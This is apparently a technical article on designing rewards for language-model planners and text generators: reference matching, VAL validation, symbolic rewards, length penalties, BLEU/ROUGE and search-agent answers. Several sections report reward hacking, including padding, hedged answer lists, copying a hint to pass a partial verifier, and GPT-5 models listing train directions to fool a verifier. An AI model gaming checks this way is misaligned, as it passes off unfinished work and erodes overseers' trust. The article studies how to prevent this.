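A missing step often makes a plan fail, while an extra one may only waste time. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, in the 2026 revision of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, built this difference into a metric for plans that language models write. They compare each plan with one from a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a valid plan using exact rules about what each action requires and changes. For a plan that doesn't work, the length factor is

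1 − |M − N|/(κ · max(M, N))

where κ is 1 if the plan is shorter than the optimal plan and 2 otherwise. If the reference is an optimal plan of four actions, a two-action plan gets a factor of 0.5 and a six-action plan gets 0.83. The optimal plan is the shortest one that works, so any shorter plan must be missing something. Plans that do work lose marks only for being longer than the optimum.

Adding any action to a two-action plan raises this factor from 0.5 to 0.75, but Armony and colleagues also divide the plan's total similarity by M, which exactly cancels the increase. Useless actions that resemble nothing in the reference therefore leave the score unchanged up to the reference length and lower it beyond that. They designed the metric for evaluation and suggest it could serve as a training signal, but didn't train a model with it.

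*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* makes a similar choice in a reward for text. Its penalty is 0 when the response length is within a band around the reference length. Outside the band, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance from the band, with a larger weight on responses that are too short. BLEU, a precision-based translation metric, penalises only translations that are too short.

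### When the reference has the wrong length

All of these corrections except a fixed limit assume that the reference is about as long as a good plan. That is reasonable for an optimal plan from a symbolic planner, but a recorded plan may contain detours. A reference can also be too short. If it begins "find an apple" and the apple is in a closed fridge, a robot that can't search by itself needs extra steps to reach it.

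The table gives two examples in which the planner's plan works and shares four actions with the reference. In the middle column, the reference has six actions, and the planner leaves out two that are detours. In the last column, the reference has four actions, and the planner adds two search steps that the robot needs.

| Reward | Reference too long | Reference too short |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.67 | 1 |
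| c/max(M, N) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 × N/M | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| REVER | 0.47 | 0.47 |

An exact copy of the reference scores 1 under every reward in the table. If the reference is too long, the planner learns to copy its detours and wastes steps. If the reference is too short, the copy fails because the robot never finds the apple, yet every reward except recall scores it higher than the plan that works. A stricter length correction widens that gap.

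A tolerance band helps if the errors are small. With a band from two thirds to one and a half times the reference length, neither plan would get a separate length penalty, though both would still lose points for imperfect matching. Using several references helps with both problems. Armony and colleagues generate up to five low-cost plans per task and compare the model's plan with the most similar one. But when the right length depends on things the reference doesn't record, such as where the apple is, the designer has to check whether the plan works, and can then use a length term to choose among working plans.

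## How to score a plan by running or validating it

To find out whether a plan works, a designer needs a model of the world, which can be a full simulator or a much simpler set of facts and rules. Researchers often write these in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description has two files, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The domain file defines the types of object, their possible relationships and the available actions. The task file lists the objects in one problem, the initial state and the goal.

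### What a verifier checks

Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. To put an apple in the fridge, for example, the robot must be at the fridge and holding the apple, and the fridge must be open. Afterwards the apple is in the fridge and the robot's hand is empty.

VAL, a widely used PDDL validator, works through a plan one action at a time. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), it checks whether each action's preconditions hold and then whether the final state matches the goal. If either check fails, it returns an error.

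Suppose the task is to put an apple in a closed fridge, and there are two apples in the kitchen. The reference plan is "find apple 1, pick up apple 1, find the fridge, open the fridge, put apple 1 in the fridge". Here are two other plans:

- Different plan: find the fridge, open the fridge, find apple 2, pick up apple 2, find the fridge, put apple 2 in the fridge.
- Near-copy: the reference without "open the fridge".

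| Reward | Different plan | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| LCS | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Position | 0 | 0.60 |
| Prefix, p/N | 0 | 0.60 |
| Verifier | Valid | Invalid |

Every overlap reward scores the near-copy higher than the different plan, but the near-copy fails. After its first three actions, the robot is holding apple 1 in front of a closed fridge, so the last action is impossible. The different plan works, and a verifier accepts it because the goal doesn't specify which apple to use.

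*Ego2World* (2026) is a benchmark that turns cooking videos into simulated tasks. It records how many of the reference's key action types a planner attempted, but doesn't use this figure as a main way to rank planners. A planner can attempt the right type of action on the wrong object, or when that action is impossible.

In tests by Armony and colleagues, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action.

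A verifier also removes the reward for padding. Adding actions to a plan that already works doesn't raise its score, and adding an impossible action makes the plan fail. The 24-action list that earned a perfect LCS reward starts by putting down an apple the robot isn't holding, so VAL would reject it. VAL would also reject the hedged plan that leaves the apple on the countertop instead of the table.

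Validation still doesn't penalise harmless extra actions, because a plan with a pointless trip across the kitchen remains valid. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) describes one way to penalise them. It normally accepts any plan that passes VAL, without comparing it to a reference plan. Where cost matters, it also requires the plan's cost to match the lowest that a symbolic planner found, though the actions may differ.

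VAL checks the state after the last action, whereas EmbodiedBench stops once the goal is met. VAL would therefore reject a plan that puts the apple in the fridge and then takes it out again.

### Training a small planner with VAL

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL both to test a planner and to train it. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains, with solutions from a symbolic planner. They then tested it on 1,000 new problems from the same domains and 500 problems from two domains absent from the training data.

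| Training | Valid plans, familiar domains | Valid plans, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, standard format | 82.9% | 0% |
| Supervised, anonymised names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Supervised, compact format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Compact format, VAL reward after one supervised pass | 78.1% | 0% |

The supervised models in the table each trained for three passes. Anonymising replaced meaningful names such as "truck" with arbitrary symbols, and the compact format removed timestamps, brackets and an end marker. Neither change affects whether a plan works, but both lowered the average by more than ten points. The effect varied greatly between domains. Anonymising cut valid plans from 98% to 0% in the Maintenance domain, and the compact format cut them from 90% to 4% in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks.

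The model had evidently learned a lot about how plans in these domains usually look. But the anonymised version doesn't show how much the meanings of the names mattered, because it also gave each problem its own set of symbols. The model couldn't learn that a particular symbol always stood for the same action.

#### The reward

For reinforcement learning, Belcamino and colleagues used a reward based on VAL's output:

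- +1 if the plan is valid and reaches the goal
- +0.1 if the plan is syntactically valid but doesn't reach the goal
- −0.1 if an action's preconditions aren't met
- 0 for a syntax error or any other failure

Belcamino and colleagues started from a model trained for one supervised pass in the compact format, because the untrained model almost never earned a reward. Half a pass of GRPO raised the model's share of valid plans from 51.9% to 80.1%. They conclude that training with this reward reaches its ceiling in about half as many passes as supervised training. But each pass took roughly five times as long, so the total training time was no shorter.

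The comparison within the compact format favours the verifier most. Training with the VAL reward reached 78.1% after one full pass, compared with 72.2% for supervised training alone. Blocksworld rose from 4% to 92%, but Parking fell from 62% to 14%. These are single runs, so some of the differences between domains may be due to chance.

The reward is also flawed because a plan that VAL can't read scores higher than a readable plan with an impossible action. If two of the three plans sampled for a problem contain impossible actions and the third has a syntax error, GRPO gives the unreadable plan an advantage of +1.41 and the other two −0.71 each. Starting from a model that already wrote well-formed plans would have made this rare. A designer could avoid it altogether by giving syntax errors the lowest reward.

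#### Why the reward did not help with new domains

In the unseen domains, the model wrote correct PDDL and rarely broke a precondition. Its plans usually looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The reward of +0.1 for harmless plans could encourage this, but the supervised models did the same, so the reward isn't the cause.

The VAL reward does not require the model to copy a reference, but it was applied only to problems from the ten familiar domains, so a planner can earn it by learning more about those domains. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that the model's size, the number of training domains or the way they represented the problems may matter more for transfer than the reward.

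Their result covers one small model and two unseen domains, and much larger models do far better. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models 360 new planning problems and checked every answer with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best symbolic planner in the comparison solved 234 within its time and memory limits. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. It often recognised a familiar domain from its structure alone, but its score also fell little in the four domains it never identified.

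### Correctness first, then length

A reward of 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise is sparse, so designers often add partial credit, which can again reward padding. Armony and colleagues measure the share of a plan that a robot could carry out before the first impossible action. This measure is useful for evaluation but would make a poor reward. A four-action plan that fails at its third action scores 2/4, and adding four harmless trips at the start would raise the score to 6/8.

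In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead give a plan partial credit for the goals it meets. They trained an eight-billion-parameter planner on household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a robotics benchmark. Each task has a formal description of its objects, initial state and goal. A symbolic engine runs each plan in milliseconds and records which goals hold at the end and which actions broke a precondition.

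Unlike VAL, the engine keeps going after a broken precondition, so that it can give feedback on the rest of the plan. If the planner puts a candle in a basket without opening it first, the engine may still count the candle as being in the basket, but it records an error. The reward is

R = −0.5 + 2.5 · g − e + 0.5 · s

where g is the share of goals met, e is 1 if there was any error and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if every goal was met and 0 otherwise.

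| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| All goals met, no errors | 2.5 |
| All goals met, at least one error | 1.5 |
| 80% of goals met, no errors | 1.5 |
| 60% of goals met, no errors | 1.0 |
| Half of goals met, at least one error | −0.25 |
| No goals met, no errors | −0.5 |

Useless actions don't raise the score here, and an impossible action in an otherwise clean plan lowers it by a full point. But the penalty is the same for one error as for ten, so once a plan contains an error, the planner can keep adding guesses that might meet another goal, just as it can under recall. Such a plan can't score above 1.5, so training should still favour a clean one if the planner ever samples it. The planner doesn't seem to have exploited the flat penalty, since the error rate fell during reinforcement learning from 4.1% to 0.2% on one test set and from 9.5% to 2.0% on another.

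#### When to apply length pressure

A length penalty can lead a planner to drop needed steps and, under GRPO, can reward wrong plans for being short. Shi and colleagues avoid both problems by applying their length term only to plans that meet every goal without errors, and only while the planner's overall success rate is close to its best so far.

A successful response gets a bonus of 0.5 if it is at most 200 tokens longer than the shortest successful response seen for that task. Beyond that, the bonus shrinks and eventually becomes a penalty of about 0.5. For hard tasks, where fewer than half of the eight sampled plans succeed, the allowance is 400 tokens. Even the longest successful response therefore scores about 2.0 in total, more than any failed plan can.

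| Training | Success | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3% | Not reported here |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.3% | Not reported here |
| Plus symbolic reward | 96.2% | 999 |
| Plus length term, fixed allowance | 96.9% | 194 |
| Plus length term, adaptive allowance | 97.3% | 207 |

An episode counts as a success if the planner meets all goals without errors. On the 194 test episodes, the rise from 96.2% to 97.3% amounts to about two more successes, and on a second test set the success rate fell from 94.3% to 94.0%. So the length term didn't clearly improve planning, but it shortened responses by 79% without making planning worse.

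Most of the missing tokens were probably reasoning. The supervised model's plans averaged 14 to 18 actions, which have to fit into the 207 tokens that remain. Shi and colleagues don't give action counts for the models trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether the plans themselves became shorter.

The shorter reasoning lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that wasn't part of the training, from 37.8% to 30.0% with the adaptive allowance and to 25.6% with the fixed one. Accuracy barely changed on MATH500, an easier set of problems.

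Shi and colleagues didn't train a planner with an overlap reward for comparison, so their results show that a symbolic reward works well but not how much better it is than matching.

### Rewarding a plan for helping an executor

Some planners write advice in ordinary language for another model, the executor, which chooses the individual actions. VAL can't check this kind of plan. A designer can instead reward the planner when the executor completes the task, but a strong executor may succeed despite a bad plan.

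Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, deal with this by running the executor twice, once with the plan and once without. The plan earns a reward only if it improves the result:

- (1 + α)^(n − m) if the executor completes more of the task with the plan than without it
- 0 otherwise

Here n is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, m is the number it took with the plan, and α is 0.2. If a plan turns a 12-step failure into a 10-step success, it earns 1.2², or 1.44. The total reward is the sum of the results for two executors, a novice and an expert that share the same base model, plus a point for correct formatting.

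When a task is scored only as success or failure, this comparison gives every plan 0 if the executor succeeds without help, because no plan can improve on that. This avoids rewarding the planner for easy tasks, but it also doesn't reward a plan that makes the executor faster on those tasks or penalize one that makes it fail.

The step factor has no upper limit in the printed formula. A plan that turns a 30-step failure into a 10-step success would earn 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and could dominate its group.

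Si and colleagues tested the planner on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, with GPT-4.1 as the executor.

| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.6 |
| Plus reward for the executor's completion rate | 81.5 |
| Plus reward for improvement | 84.0 |

The average without the step factor was 83.2, so most of the 2.5-point gain over the completion-rate reward came from comparing runs with and without the plan, or from using two executors. As intended, the step factor reduced the average number of steps, from 10.4 to 9.4 on tasks in familiar settings. Si and colleagues found that a larger α saved few additional steps and lowered the score.

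#### TraceLift and the quality of reasoning

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, apply a similar idea to mathematics and programming with a method called TraceLift. (These are not the Han of *Cliff* or the Shi of *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*.) The planner writes only the reasoning. A fixed executor reads it and writes the answer, which a program then checks. The reward is

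0.5 · v + 0.5 · q · u

where v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The last term, u, is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each measured over three attempts.

Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts without the reasoning and in all three with it, so u is 0.67. If the quality score is 0.9 and the answer is correct, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.80. If the executor always solves the problem without the reasoning, u is 0 and the reward is 0.5, whatever the quality score.

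The quality score comes from a separate model. To train it, Han and colleagues took 6,000 problems with good reasoning and made several flawed copies of the reasoning for each, for example by adding an arithmetic slip or leaving out a case. On new mathematics problems, the model scored the good version higher in 99% of comparisons.

They then removed parts of the reward to see what mattered. The table gives the share of programming problems solved with a seven-billion-parameter planner.

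| Reward | Solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.49% |
| Correct answer only | 52.28% |
| Correct answer plus quality, without u | 51.55% |
| Quality times u, without the correct answer | 52.69% |
| TraceLift, with a prompted judge for quality | 51.54% |
| TraceLift | 54.89% |

The prompted judge was an ordinary language model given the same grading criteria but not trained to tell good reasoning from flawed copies. It gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples, with a mean score of 0.990. Because q is almost always 1, the reward is practically 0.5 · v + 0.5 · u.

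This reward did no better than checking the answer alone, probably because the baseline in its formula cancels out. The baseline is the success rate without reasoning, which is the same for every response to a problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. That leaves only the success rate with the reasoning, which is another measure of whether the answer is correct. The baseline affects training only when q varies between responses.

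Rewarding the quality of reasoning without checking its usefulness also failed to help. Reasoning can be clear and well organised but leave out the detail the executor needs. One task was to count the vowels in a word, with a special rule for a final "y". A planner trained on correct answers alone could list "y" as an ordinary vowel and also describe the special rule, so an executor following its plan would count the letter twice. The TraceLift planner kept the two cases separate.

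Rewarding only correct answers, with no reward or penalty for length, also led to longer reasoning. Near the end of training, the reasoning averaged 166 tokens, compared with 136 for TraceLift and 128 for the original model.

For two other models, Han and colleagues found smaller gains over answer checking in programming, of 2.0 and 2.4 points. These results support treating the quality of reasoning as separate from the correctness of the answer. They show that the reasoning helped an executor, but not that every step was sound. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the executor has to attempt each problem several times for every piece of reasoning.

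### A partial verifier can be gamed too

A verifier protects against reward hacking only as far as its checks go. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives an extreme example. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The verifier ended up accepting 99.4% of answers when only 2.2% were correct.

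The paper proves that the verifier's records can't reveal such a problem. Training produces the same prompts, responses and rewards whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because it never uses the true answers. A designer therefore can't find the errors by studying the reward curve, but the proof doesn't rule out finding them in other ways, such as by reading the answers.

The researchers fixed the problem by auditing accepted answers to find out whether they were really correct. They then adjusted each training step to make the errors they found less likely, without slowing the rise in accepted answers. The model reached 97.2% correct when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

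#### Passing the check without learning the rule

In that experiment the researchers planted the shortcut, but Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that models can discover one themselves. They gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave every train the right direction, so a model could pass by listing each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west") without finding a general rule.

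To detect answers that list trains by name instead of giving a rule, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and check the same answer again. The list fails after the renaming, while a rule about red cars still works.

On the 250 hardest problems, GPT-5 nano used this shortcut 184 times, GPT-5 mini used it 59 times at its highest reasoning setting, and the larger GPT-5 used it once. GPT-4o and the other models that the researchers believe were not trained with verifiers never used it. More reasoning made the problem worse for GPT-5 mini, which used no shortcuts at its lowest setting.

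Comparisons between commercial models can't establish the cause, because the companies don't publish their training methods in full. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in the verifier. With the original verifier, the scores before and after renaming began to diverge around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With a verifier that renamed the trains, there was almost no gap.

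#### When the description of the task is wrong

A planner's verifier has similar weaknesses if its description of the world is incomplete. If the rules don't require a fridge to be open before the robot puts something in it, the planner can learn to skip opening it. Those plans will pass the verifier, but a real robot following them would bump into the closed door.

Language models increasingly write these descriptions too, which adds another source of error. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they often write valid PDDL that leaves out necessary facts, such as which places are connected. In a logistics domain, a symbolic planner could solve about 13% of the problems from the initial descriptions, and about 78% after the model revised the descriptions using the planner's feedback.

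This kind of feedback can reveal that a problem has no solution, but it may not reveal that the goal differs from the instruction. Shi and colleagues found such a mismatch in the official description of a BEHAVIOR task. The instruction was to place three Easter eggs next to a single tree, but the formal goal put one of them next to a shrub. A verifier using that goal would reject a plan that follows the instruction.

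### Choosing between matching, validation and execution

| Method | What it needs | Time per plan | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference matching | A good plan for each task | Almost none | Working plans that differ from the reference, and near-copies that fail |
| Symbolic validation | The initial state, the goal and rules for every action | Milliseconds | Anything the rules or the goal leave out |
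| Full execution | A simulator or a robot | Seconds to minutes | Harm that the goal doesn't mention, and errors in the simulator |

Validation is fast enough to use on every training response. At ten milliseconds each, a symbolic engine would check the 351,000 responses from one of Wu and colleagues' training passes in under an hour, while their simulator would take more than 10,000 hours. Validation would therefore save most of the time that ORBIT saves over online training by matching against a reference.

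The main work in validation is writing the rules, which is manageable for a fixed set of household actions. Shi and colleagues needed only 34 actions to cover 1,000 tasks. A program derived 20 of them from the goals of those tasks, and a language model reviewed the proposals. Validation is harder when the robot has to work out the state of the room from a camera, which Shi and colleagues describe as an open problem.

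Validation also works poorly when the planner has to search. If the apple is in the fridge, a verifier with access to its location will reject a plan that checks the table and then stops, even if the table was a sensible place to look first. In that case it is better to run the plan and let the planner respond to what it finds.

Matching makes most sense when nobody can write the rules or run the plans, or as partial credit for a planner that almost never succeeds. But Shi and colleagues' symbolic reward gives partial credit without a reference, so if the rules exist, rare success alone is not a reason to choose matching.

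A designer who trains with a symbolic verifier should still run some of the accepted plans in a full simulator, because the verifier's mistakes don't show up in its own records. If 10% of accepted plans fail in the simulator, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one failure, and at 108 seconds per plan the sample takes an hour and a half to run. Correcting the planner may take many more simulator runs, but the designer can often add the missing rule to the verifier instead.

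## How to compare free text with a reference answer

A simulator can't run a summary, an explanation or an answer to a factual question, but the designer often has a reference text, so the reward has to compare the model's text with that. This is harder than comparing plans, because free text has no fixed list of actions and a writer can say the same thing in many ways.

### ROUGE and BLEU on one sentence

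BLEU, a metric for translations, and ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, count matching n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs, while ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence of words. ROUGE began as a recall measure, but researchers often report its F1 version.

BLEU uses precision. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that match the reference, then

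BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU clips its counts, as CIDEr-D does, so repeating a word more often than the reference does earns no extra credit. Against the reference "the apple is in the fridge", the output "the the the the the the" has a single-word precision of 2/6, instead of the 6/6 it would have without clipping. The brevity penalty, BP, offsets precision's bias towards short outputs. It is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the output's length and r the reference's.

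The table scores four outputs against the same reference.

| Output | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the apple is in | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| the apple is in the drawer | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| the apple is in the drawer or the fridge | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| look inside the refrigerator for it | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The third output adds "or the fridge" to a wrong answer as a hedge. Recall rises to a perfect score, F1 falls slightly, and BLEU falls by about a third. BLEU falls more than F1 because the three extra words create 12 new n-grams, and only "fridge" and "the fridge" match the reference. This is the main reason to expect a precision-based reward to resist padding better than recall does.

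None of these metrics measures whether the output is true. "The apple is in the drawer" is wrong and gets a BLEU of 0.76, while the last output is right and gets 0. (Many implementations smooth the counts, which would give it a small positive score.)

The brevity penalty can also reward padding. If BLEU counted only single words, an output of c words with m matches to a reference of r words would score (m/c) · exp(1 − r/c), which is highest when c equals r. A model that can't add more matching words therefore does best by adding non-matching ones until it reaches the reference length, as it does under REVER's length penalty. Full BLEU behaves similarly for longer texts. If a 20-word output matches the first half of a 40-word reference exactly, it scores 0.37, and adding 20 non-matching words at the end raises the score to 0.48.

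### A summariser trained on ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles, first by imitating reference summaries and then with ROUGE-L as a reinforcement-learning reward. They also trained a version on a mixture of the two objectives. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

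| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the least readable summaries. Its most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of a motor race ended with "To lead 2,000 laps" and then single words such as "In" and "And". It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the imitation model's more readable version.

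The scores in the table are F1 scores, so recall alone can't explain the fragments, but F1's low break-even probability may. At an F1 of 0.4, a word needs only about a 20% chance of matching to be worth adding, and common words such as "in" often reach that. Paulus and colleagues didn't test this explanation. When they used ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

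The mixed objective worked because imitation penalises unlikely English, which ROUGE does not. It raised ROUGE less than optimising ROUGE alone did, but its output was rated the best of the three.

### The case for BLEU

Results like this hurt the reputation of overlap rewards, but Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU worked well as a reward for training models to follow general instructions.

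The first test measured how often BLEU agrees with people. It used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, and reference answers from several strong models. With five references, BLEU gave the user's preferred answer the higher score 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user's preference 65.1% of the time, and two reward models, which are language models trained on human preferences to score answers, matched it about 76% to 78% of the time. Neither BLEU's precision nor its brevity penalty did well alone.

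They then used BLEU as a GRPO reward on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning on the same references, GRPO with an eight-billion-parameter reward model, and GRPO with random rewards. The table gives averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
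|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | Not tested |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU improved all three models and came within 2.4 points of the reward model, and it took at most an eighth of the time to compute. The random-reward runs show that the gains didn't come from GRPO alone. The 7B model trained on BLEU scored highest for factual accuracy on two of three question sets and nearly tied for highest on the third.

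BLEU did less well against supervised fine-tuning on the references, which beat it on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama after the same number of training steps. Chang and colleagues point out that comparing such different methods is never entirely fair. Still, a designer who already has good references should try fine-tuning on them for longer before using them for reinforcement learning.

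#### Output length under BLEU

The BLEU-trained models show no sign of runaway length. Their answers averaged 686, 922 and 578 tokens, in the order of the table, compared with 947, 1,260 and 675 after supervised fine-tuning and 554, 701 and 764 after training with the reward model. The paper doesn't report lengths for the starting models, so we can't tell from these figures whether BLEU training made answers longer or shorter.

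In a blind comparison, two co-authors judged 120 answers from the two GRPO-trained 7B models, one trained with BLEU as the reward and the other with a reward model. The first annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%. These percentages include ties, so the second annotator preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%.

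No run used recall alone, but one combined BLEU with ROUGE-L in a harmonic mean. With five references per prompt and 1,000 training prompts, that run averaged 41.6, compared with 44.2 for BLEU alone. The difference is consistent with the argument for precision, but each figure comes from a single run, and output lengths are not available.

GRPO can reinforce words the reward doesn't favour. For example, the BLEU-trained 3B model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Chang and colleagues suggest that training amplified a tendency already present in the Qwen models.

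#### Where BLEU fails

BLEU scores agreed poorly with human judgments on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different. For example, "x = 1/2" and "the answer is 0.5" share no words.

Making the model reason before answering did not help either. The 7B model's average fell from 45.3 to 38.6 when the team required a reasoning section and computed BLEU only on the final answer. They also changed the batch size and length limit, so the reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

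BLEU also depends heavily on the reference. When the team trained the 7B model on references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model averaged 34.6, about the same as before training, while references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 42.4. Gemini writes at least as well as Claude, but its references averaged 670 tokens and the model could write only 512 during training. BLEU also did worse in the agreement test as the difference in length between the reference and the answers grew. References should therefore be about as long as the answers the designer wants.

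### Learned similarity instead of shared words

A metric can use embeddings to compare meanings. BERTScore uses contextual embeddings to pair each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, so "refrigerator" can match "fridge". Embedding rewards did worse than exact matching in ORBIT, but they are more necessary for free text than for lists of household actions.

BERTScore still measures similarity, not quality. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces PrefBERT, a small model with 150 million parameters that reads a reference and an answer and predicts a quality rating. It was trained on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5.

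The paper compares four rewards by using each to train a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Three compare the answer with a reference. The fourth, GRM, is a larger reward model that receives only the prompt and the answer. GPT-4 and four of the paper's authors then rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
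| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM, without a reference | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

PrefBERT's average human rating of 3.36 is probably too low, since the paper gives it 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three datasets. Correcting the average would still leave PrefBERT first among the trained models and GRM last.

The reward without a reference caused the worst padding. By step 60, the GRM-trained model was writing up to the 1,024-token limit, and its reward had levelled off. GPT-4 gave these answers the highest average rating in the table, but the human raters found them too long.

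The models trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore both ended up writing close to 185 words, the average length of the references, so neither reward caused padding here. The problem with both rewards was a weak signal. During training, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. Both models tended to give generic answers, and the ROUGE-L model repeated 8.6% of its word pairs, up from 4.7% before training. Li and colleagues don't say which version of ROUGE-L they used. These lengths are what one would expect from F1, but a recall version might have behaved differently.

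A learned metric can bring its own errors into training. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways this happens:

- Errors in the human ratings happen to link some feature of the text with high scores.
- The feature really does occur more often in good answers, but it isn't what makes them good. Length could be one example.
- Training leads the model to write text unlike anything the metric learned from, a problem known as covariate shift.

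In each case the metric can do well on held-out examples and still reward bad text, because reinforcement learning makes the flawed pattern more common. Good agreement with people before training is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe, whether the reward is a learned metric or BLEU, which had 74.2% agreement.

### Short answers from search agents

A search agent is a language model that looks up documents before answering a question. The reference answer is usually a name, a date or a short phrase, so padding in the agent's answer is easy to see. Suppose the question is "Who was president of the United States when Citibank was founded?" and the reference answer is "James Madison".

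| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Madison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| President James Madison | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| James Madison or Thomas Jefferson | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| James Monroe | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact match requires the answer to have the same words as the reference and nothing else, ignoring differences such as capitalization. Containment, also known as cover exact match, gives full marks if the reference appears anywhere in the answer.

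An agent that has correctly narrowed the answer to Madison or Jefferson can always score 1 under containment by naming both. Under exact match, it should name only the more likely one. Under F1, naming both always scores 0.57, so hedging scores higher on average if the agent's best guess has less than a 57% chance of being right.

#### Recall and containment

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch* (not the Wu of ORBIT), used token recall as a reward, and their model learned to add a lot of irrelevant information to its answers. They then subtracted a length penalty:

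0.2 · min(max(log₂(a/(8b)), 0), 4)

Here a is the length of the answer and b is the length of the reference. The penalty made answers much shorter, but the model still exploited the reward by listing possible answers. It could do this because the penalty stays at zero until the answer is eight times as long as the reference. If the reference is a two-word name, the model can list eight such names without penalty. The penalty also never exceeds 0.8, so a list of any length that contains the right answer still earns a reward of at least 0.2.

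Training on a judge's verdict of whether the answer agreed with the reference scored 34.7 points higher than training on plain recall and 19.5 points higher than training on recall with the penalty. But these scores came from the same kind of model as the training judge, which favours the method trained on that judge's verdicts.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *ZeroSearch* that an "exact match" reward made answers excessively long, because longer answers were more likely to include the right one. They probably mean containment, which checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer, since strict exact match gives a score of 0 to any answer with extra words. They switched to F1 and give no measurements of the problem.

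#### Exact match, containment and F1 compared

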